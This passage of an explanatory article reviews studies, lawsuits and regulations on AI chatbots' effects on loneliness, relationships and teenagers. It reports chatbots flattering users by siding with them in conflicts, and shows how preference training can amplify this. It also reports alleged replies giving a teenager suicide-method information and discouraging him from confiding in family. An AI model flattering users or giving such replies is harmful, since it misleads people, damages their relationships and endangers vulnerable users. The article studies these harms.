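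Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact, but no clear improvement in mood or general well-being.

Surprisingly, about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical questions are often a reason to talk to somebody. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT how to bleed a radiator no longer phones his brother about it. In 7.7% of the written answers about the two weeks, participants said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Zhao and colleagues are right, studies of companion apps alone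 will miss part of the effect.

The results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up something for two weeks may expect to feel better. Participants had also agreed to do without AI for $40 a week, an offer the most attached users might have refused.

Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the other, so uneven dropout may have affected the result. The ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference in use between the groups by then, which makes it harder to explain why the effect lasted.

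This is still the best evidence about established users, and it suggests that AI assistants slightly reduce people's contact with each other. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not benefit more from the break, but those with older accounts did.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect its users' existing relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed the behaviour users described about 50% more often than people did. For posts from a Reddit forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

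Cheng and colleagues had about 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning them to a version that tended to take their side or one that did not. Afterwards, users of the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

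Because of random assignment, the two groups were, on average, equally to blame for their conflicts, so the chatbots must have caused the difference. The experiment alone does not show which group judged itself more accurately, but the Reddit comparison suggests that the flattering advice was too lenient. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, but some may have apologised later anyway.

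Users have trouble noticing when a chatbot sides with them too readily because they like the result. If it advises a user against apologizing after a quarrel, the other person may never know. Such validation can be more dangerous when the user is unwell. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit discussions in which some people valued a chatbot's validation and others worried that it was reinforcing delusions.

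Developers don't have to want a flattering model to produce one. In a common form of training, people compare two replies and choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that two replies about a quarrel are equally well written, and that people choose the one that takes their side 60% of the time. The difference in score is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The developers next adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and training reaches its mathematical optimum, the odds of taking the user's side change as follows:

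$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model originally took the user's side half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new odds of it doing so are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which means it agrees with the user about 98% of the time. The example shows how training can exaggerate a mild preference among the raters, although real training usually stops short of the optimum and developers can reward honesty too.

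Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another part of the training that limited sycophancy.

Early ratings can also be a poor guide to what users will want later. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, which did not study sycophancy, the warm versions lost most of their advantage within a month. A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would therefore make it warmer than regular users would choose.

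### A year with a companion

Most of these trials lasted a month or less. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher on these measures in the second survey tended to have lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being a year earlier.

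Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this to time with other people. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. An increase of one standard deviation in that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

so this route accounts for a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny. Adding the rest of the association, which was not statistically significant, brings it to about 0.08.

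People who use chatbots more may be less happy because chatbots take up evenings they would have spent with friends, or because lonely people use chatbots more. A woman who moves to a city where she knows nobody will see fewer people, be less happy and perhaps talk to a chatbot more, and she might be unhappier still without it. Discouraging her from using it would help her if the first explanation is right, but would take away one of her few comforts if the second is.

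The survey doesn't show which reading is right. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only at the second survey, together with well-being and current chatbot use, so the data don't show which changed first. Chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct link with well-being a year later. Both readings could also be true of the same person, if loneliness leads her to a chatbot and the chatbot makes her less likely to go out.

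The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to the first reading, because people who lost their AI assistants saw more of each other. It also suggests that the average effect is small. But its participants mostly wanted help with tasks, and nobody has run a similar trial on people who mainly use companion chatbots. Zhang and colleagues also did not reach everyone who might be badly affected, since only 37% of their original participants returned and the most intensive users were less likely to return.

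In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults how much they wanted to use AI for practical purposes, entertainment, company or escape from their problems, then questioned them again a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind later reported more problematic use. Those whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on a problematic-use scale from 1 to 5. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for most of this link, and how often people used AI accounted for much less.

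Serious problems were rare. Only seven people scored above the middle of the scale, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree" across its statements. On the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues adapted, turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety counts as one sign of a problem, so people who use AI to manage their feelings are likely to score higher partly because two sets of questions cover nearly the same thing.

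In a 2024 experiment, some of these adults were asked to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. A year later, problematic use was not clearly more common among them than among the other participants. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but being asked to confide in a chatbot for a few weeks does not seem to have given many people a lasting habit. This may not hold for people who choose to confide in one.

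### What appeals to teenagers

Researchers are reluctant to assign children to months of companionship with a chatbot, so the evidence on adolescents is more indirect. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed two short conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. In both, a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored her ideas, and the chatbot gave similar advice. One chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen, while the other was kind but said that AI doesn't experience feelings.

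The children more often preferred the warm chatbot, while parents were more likely than their children to choose the other one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 and to the other at 2.83. The children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other or liked both.

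The children only read the conversations, and liking a chatbot after fewer than 200 words is very different from depending on it. But the experiment shows that a developer can change how close children feel to a chatbot without changing its advice much. It also suggests that the warm style appeals most to children who already have difficulties, which is one way lonely people could become heavy users.

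Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. Some writers found comfort in companion chatbots or used them to practise difficult conversations. Others described dependence, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from friends. The researchers had searched for words associated with attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are. But writers who knew the chatbot was artificial still described guilt and grief. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew that ELIZA was a program when she asked him to leave the room while she used it.

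### When reliance becomes overreliance

A person can be attached to a chatbot without being worse off. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help in managing feelings, and calls it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. For example, a widower who talks to his chatbot every night and has lunch with his son on Sundays relies on it emotionally. This would become overreliance if he stopped answering his son's calls or couldn't decide about the house until the chatbot approved.

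Nguyen and colleagues distinguish both from relational harm, the bad consequences of the relationship. They read 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, leaving out pure role play. They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, or 12 conversations.

The 63.2% figure counts every conversation in which at least one message contained such a behaviour. If each message from the user had an independent 2% chance of containing such a behaviour, a conversation with 50 user messages would have about a 64% chance of being counted. The actual share of users' messages that contained one was 9.8%. The conversations came from volunteers, and the chats would often not show harm that happened outside them. The study is more useful as a description of what to look for than as an estimate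 of how many users are in trouble.

### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

Some families blame chatbots for a death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, withdrew from other activities and came to experience the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no court finding on whether the chatbot caused his death.

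The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit in November 2025. It argued that Adam had got around its safety measures and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

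An authentic transcript from such a case shows what the chatbot wrote, and one dangerous reply is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards always work. A transcript can also reveal a weakness that testers missed. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which testers would not discover by asking a model a single dangerous question.

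But like the incident reports on AI agents, a transcript can't show how often harm occurs, and it rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot. If 100 million Americans use chatbots, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000, even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have talked to one beforehand. So what was said in the conversations is much better evidence of a chatbot's effect than the fact that they took place.

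Lawsuits don't include the people whom chatbots helped. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported that 30 credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. Like the lawsuits, these accounts are case reports, and nobody can check what the students would otherwise have done. Even if a chatbot helps many people, the company still has to fix a fault that endangers a few.

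### The rules in California and China

California's SB 243 requires disclosure and a crisis procedure for chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

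China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. Under the draft, companies could not design services to replace social contact or encourage dependence, and they had to look for signs of dependence and intervene. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for a person to take over when a user expressed suicidal intent, and for a guardian's consent before minors used emotional companionship services.

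The crisis procedures are the best justified. The transcripts suggest that automatic safeguards can fail, and Heinz and colleagues needed staff to step in even with a chatbot designed for therapy. No trial has shown that these procedures save lives, but a company doesn't need proof that companionship is harmful on average to prepare for a user in danger. The ban on sexual content for minors doesn't require that proof either.

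There is only weak evidence that it helps to remind users they are talking to a machine. The teenagers on Reddit already knew this, so a reminder every three hours may change little. The children in the study by Kim and colleagues did feel less close to the chatbot that denied having feelings, but its whole manner was different, so the denial may not be the reason. Time spent with a chatbot is also a crude sign of trouble. Suh and colleagues found that people's reasons for using AI mattered more than how often they used it, and nobody in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged close to two hours a day.

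The Chinese draft's approach to dependence fits the evidence better. Kirk and colleagues showed that developers can make a model more or less likely to encourage attachment, and that more attachment brought no measurable benefit over a month. But dependence is hard to recognise in a particular user. A program that looks for it will have to read very private conversations, and will sometimes interrupt a lonely person who is coping well.

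From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the software detects distress better. Companies often test new features on randomly chosen users to see which version people use more. They could ask the same users a few months later how lonely they are and how often they see their friends, but the law doesn't require this.
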